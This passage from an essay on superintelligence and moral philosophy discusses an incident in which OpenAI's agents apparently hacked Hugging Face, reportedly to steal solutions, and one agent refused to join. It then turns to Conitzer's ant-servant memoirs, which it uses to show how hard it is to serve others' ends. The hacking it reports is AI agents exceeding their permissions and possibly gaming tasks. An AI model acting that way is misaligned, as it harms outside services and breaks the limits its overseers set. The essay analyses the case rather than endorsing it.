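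The attack could have looked the same whatever the agents thought humans were worth, so it doesn't show that they had no view on the matter. Their motive is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions, and METR wants deeper study of what drives such behaviour and how training produces it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. None of the agents was a superintelligence, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, so other models might behave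 differently.

A copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong quotes an agent that described another agent's activity as malicious and took no part. A Kantian could say that the agent recognised a reason to refuse and acted on it. But a trained habit of refusing anything that looks like hacking would produce the same words and refusal, so the case can't show whether Kant or Hume was right about the link between moral judgement and action.

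### What ants could have asked for

A superintelligence that recognised what it owed us and wanted to act on it would still have to work out what that involved. For Kant, our duty to others includes helping them with their own ends, and people have ends only in terms they can understand. Conitzer explores this problem in his mock memoirs of humans devoted to ants, where the ants can give instructions only in their own terms.

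If the instructions reward the servants for protecting ants, things may go wrong in ways no ant could foresee. In one memoir, humans get deep satisfaction from spearing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside ant colonies to kill them there. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. Humans can foresee the mistake in stories about machines that turn the world into paperclips, but the ants couldn't understand what an anteater farm was even if someone explained it.

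Tighter instructions prevent the anteater farms but also rule out most of what would help. A fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans have learned enough biology to know why. If they may only give the ants information, they can't help, because ants can't understand infection. If they may act only in ways that ants recognise, they can steer a sick ant away from the nest, but they can't develop an antifungal drug, because no ant has a concept of one. Many colonies die out.

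The servants could instead ask what the ants would want if they understood as much as humans do. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light. Time passes more slowly for these ants, so they see other colonies develop very quickly. Conitzer doubts that there is a fact about whether ants would want this. An ant that could understand the offer would be so different from an ordinary ant that the council might learn nothing from its answer about what ordinary ants want. If the council maximised the ants' pleasure instead, it would be following its own idea of what is good for them.

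Humans are better placed than ants because they can judge many proposals by general concepts such as pain, risk and survival without following the details. If Deutsch is right, they could eventually follow the details too. Conitzer isn't confident of this. He points out that a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people have made little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

He can't give an example of an option that no human could conceive of, but he mentions a case in which a human concept fails to fit the world. Some people care about what happens to ghosts. A superintelligence that wanted to respect these people's wishes, but knew that there were no ghosts, could neither do what they asked nor exactly refuse. It would have to decide what they really cared about, perhaps the memory of the dead or their own peace of mind, and they might not accept its answer. Some of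 what the rest of us want to protect, such as freedom or staying the same person, might also fail to fit the world once a superintelligence could copy minds, merge them or change them in ways we have no words for.
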